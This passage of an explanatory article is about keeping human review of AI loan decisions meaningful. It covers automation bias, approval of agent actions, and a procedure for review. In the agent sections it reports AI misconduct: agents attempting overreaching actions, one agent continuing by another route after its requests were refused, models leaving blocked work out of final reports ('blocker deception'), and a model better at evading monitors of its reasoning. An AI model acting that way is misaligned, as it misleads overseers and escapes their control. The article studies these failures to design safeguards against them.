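- People decided by themselves, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer.
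- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
- People had to wait about half a minute for the advice.

Taken together, these designs led to less overreliance than showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But people disliked them, and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. If a lender let its officers vote on the interface, they might reject the most effective one.

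The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. In their loan experiment, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in this trait. But they always showed the AI's advice immediately, so their result does not contradict the earlier finding.

Reviewers may be asked to decide before they see the AI's advice because the advice can anchor their judgment. Someone who has already read "refuse" may look for reasons to refuse. But people can also become attached to their own first answer. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in animals' X-rays. Some saw the AI's advice from the start, and others saw it only after recording a provisional finding. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They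 also found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They did not take longer over each case.

However, Cau and Spano cite three studies from 2024 warning that the gains from deciding first may come from people moving closer to the AI's answers, including its wrong ones. The order clearly affects how much people follow advice, but it is less clear that it helps them tell good advice from bad. A lender that tries this order should therefore measure underreliance as well as overreliance.

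Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation may not have slowed down the radiologists, who had to examine every image anyway, but it could take a loan officer much longer than reviewing a recommendation. If reviewing takes one minute per file and deciding first takes four, 200 files would take 800 minutes instead of 200. If officers decided first on a random 20 files and reviewed the other 180, the work would take 260 minutes. The lender could also use those 20 files to see what its officers decide without the AI.

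Offering an explanation on request takes little of the officer's time, but many people won't ask, just as most people in the experiment by Kim's team never clicked on a link to a source. The lender should therefore keep the payslips in view and hide only secondary material, such as how the score would change if the facts were different.

The kind of effort matters too. Romeo and Conti conclude from 35 studies that getting people to verify advice for themselves is the most promising remedy for automation bias, while explanations often fail to reduce it. But they also cite research in which people were more likely to trust a system unduly when its output was harder to verify. Officers should therefore be required to do a check that is easy and relevant. An officer can sit through a compulsory wait without checking anything. An officer who has to type in the start date from the oldest payslip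 must open it, and would then see that the job is six years old.

### Learning how decisions turned out

Officers could also learn from experience when to doubt the network, provided someone tells them which decisions were wrong. Few experiments have given people that chance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 gave outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after each case.

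Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people working with AI with that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, according to their statistical model.

| Conditions | Number of results | Difference from the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
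|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations, with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback had an estimated advantage of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) when people received explanations, but made no evident difference when they received none. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only if people can use feedback to find out how reliable the AI is.

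That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The positive effect for explanations with feedback is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for several such differences and found the same pattern, but they call their analysis "by no means definitive". The −0.31 compares people who had explanations with the better of the person and the AI, so it doesn't show that explanations made people do worse than they would have with the AI's advice alone. When Haag compared explanations with advice alone, the average effect was slightly positive.

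Learning from outcomes is hard in lending because a borrower may take years to default, and nobody finds out whether refused applicants would have repaid. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is late or noisy. The lender can give quicker feedback on the facts. For example, a second officer could open every document in a sample of files and tell the first officer the next day which employment dates were wrong and which payslip showed it.

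### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

Some lenders might prefer to let officers question the system in conversation. An officer who doubts the refusal could ask, "How do you know that this job is new?" and follow up on the answer. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) tested this way of getting information with 134 people who make decisions in industry. About half used a chatbot to query a factory's data, and the rest used a dashboard of charts and tables. Each person did three tasks, from simple to hard, starting with finding the day with the lowest consumption.

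| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

On the simple task, the chatbot was clearly faster and may also have been more accurate, although the difference in accuracy was statistically significant in only some of the paper's analyses. On the other two tasks, neither interface was reliably faster or more accurate. People found the chatbot less mentally demanding, but the difference was smaller on the harder tasks. They were no more willing to act on the chatbot's answers alone than on the dashboard's, though they were more willing to rely on the chatbot after checking with another tool.

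Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so practice may explain some of the change between tasks. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a conversation makes it easy to get one fact, while a dashboard keeps many facts in view for comparison. If so, an officer could use a chatbot to find the oldest payslip but would do better with all the bank statements on screen when judging whether an income is stable.

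The experiment did not test whether questioning an AI helps people catch a wrong recommendation. A chatbot that produced the recommendation might give only reasons in favor of it, and in the experiment by Irons's team, one-sided justifications led people to miss errors. The lender should at least make the chatbot show the relevant document beside each answer.

### Approving what an agent does

In the examples so far, the officer had a finished recommendation and the documents behind it. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A loan agent might fetch the credit report, open the payslips, write to the employer and draft the refusal. The officer sees little of this work except any requests from the agent's software to approve particular actions, and the agent's report at the end.

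Approval requests can fail because there are too many or because they are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the software had approved actions automatically. Some users had turned on a mode that allows everything to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. These figures come from cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often review fails in ordinary use.

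People also approve many harmful actions when they do get a request. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent attempted seven actions that went beyond its task. People who reviewed the agent's actions in the ordinary way approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw, and people using an automatic mode approved 46%. People who had written their own rules for the agent in advance approved 67%. That last figure covers only the actions that the rules referred back to people, so it does not prove that writing rules made them careless. But among the first 94 participants, the rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than the people who reviewed actions in the ordinary way, although only 16 participants had written rules.

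A high approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved approval. Suppose 5 of 100 requests are harmful and an officer approves 97. The three refusals might have stopped three harmful actions or none. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing a request does not always stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

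Designers can reduce the number of requests by having the agent ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. This is less tiring for reviewers, but a plan can leave out important details. A loan officer who approves "verify employment" may not realise that the agent will write to the employer and reveal that the applicant wants a loan.

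Another approach is to decide which actions need a person at all. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. The software then blocks some actions, allows others, and asks about the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a middle category, in which the user gets a notice and a short time to cancel. Neither offers evidence that its scheme leads to better decisions, but both would spare the officer many pointless requests. For the loan agent, the combined rules might be:

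| Action | Response of the software |
|---|---|
| Read a payslip or credit report | Allow it and keep a record |
| Save a draft letter in the file | Notify the officer, who has 30 seconds to cancel |
| Write to the employer or send a refusal | Wait for the officer's approval |
| Delete a document from the file | Block it |

*Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that each request show whether the user can undo the action. "Allow send_email?" gives the officer almost nothing to judge. A better request would show the message and add, "This will tell the employer that the applicant has applied for a loan. You cannot undo it."

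### Reading an agent's final report

A model's final report can mislead by leaving out what went wrong along the way. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* acknowledges that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

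In the loan case, the agent might fail to open the folder of older payslips and then report, "Employment history: two months". That would be accurate for the payslips the agent had read, and the officer would have no reason to suspect there were others. The lender could instruct the agent to list every document it failed to open and every check it could not complete. Such instructions reduce omissions but don't eliminate them, so the lender should also get this information from a source other than the agent. For example, the software that opens files for the agent can automatically record each failure and show "Could not open: payslips 2020–2025" at the top of the officer's screen.

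The model's chain of thought is a less dependable backup. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. An officer would also rarely have time to read the reasoning behind dozens of steps.

### A review procedure for the lender

**Cases for full review.** In a full review, the officer reads the documents and records a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. The lender should require one when:

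- correcting a single fact would reverse a refusal
- documents conflict, or the agent could not open one
- many retrained versions of the network disagree with the decision
- the applicant challenges the decision or sends new evidence

These rules will miss errors that produce no warning, so the lender should also review a random sample of the remaining files, including approvals. If it picks 10 each working day, it will have about 200 after a month. If 2% of the remaining files contain a serious factual error, the sample should include about four of them.

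**What the reviewer records.** For a full review, the officer notes the provisional decision, the documents that settled the important facts, any missing information, and the reason for the final decision in their own words. If the officer changed the provisional decision after seeing the recommendation, the note should state what evidence led to the change. For other files, the officer need only confirm the one or two facts that could reverse the result. If every file required a long form, officers would be tempted to paste in the same text each time. The software can record the model version, the time spent and the documents opened.

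**Who can reverse the decision.** The officer who reviews the file should be able to reverse the recommendation without a manager's permission. If accepting takes one click but reversing takes a form and a signature, officers will disagree less often. When an applicant challenges a decision, a different officer with the same power should review it. The lender should also name a senior person who can suspend the network or agent if reviews reveal a fault that affects many applicants, such as reliance on postcodes. Clear powers also help to show that human involvement is more than a token, as European data protection authorities expect.

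**Signs of routine approval.** None of the following proves that officers have stopped checking, but each gives the lender something to investigate.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Officers accept nearly every recommendation | The recommendations are nearly always right | Plant files with known errors and count how many officers catch |
| Officers finish files faster than they could read the documents | The important fact was visible at once | Compare the time spent with the documents opened |
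| Many files contain the same note | The cases really are alike | Ask a second officer to review some of them without seeing the note |
| Officers accept doubtful recommendations as often as strong ones | The doubts turn out to be unfounded | Review a sample of the doubtful cases in full |
| Officers approve an agent's requests within a second or two | The requests are harmless | Move harmless actions to automatic approval and see whether officers take longer over the rest |
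| Reversals happen only after applicants complain | Officers already catch the other errors | Compare with the errors found in the random sample |

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether officers catch them, provided the lender removes those files before any decision reaches an applicant. Officers should know that the lender plants errors, but not where. Knowing this also gives them a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare. If they miss many of the planted errors, reminding them to be careful will probably achieve little while the files, deadlines and rewards stay the same. The lender would do better to give each officer fewer files or make the decisive documents easier to check.
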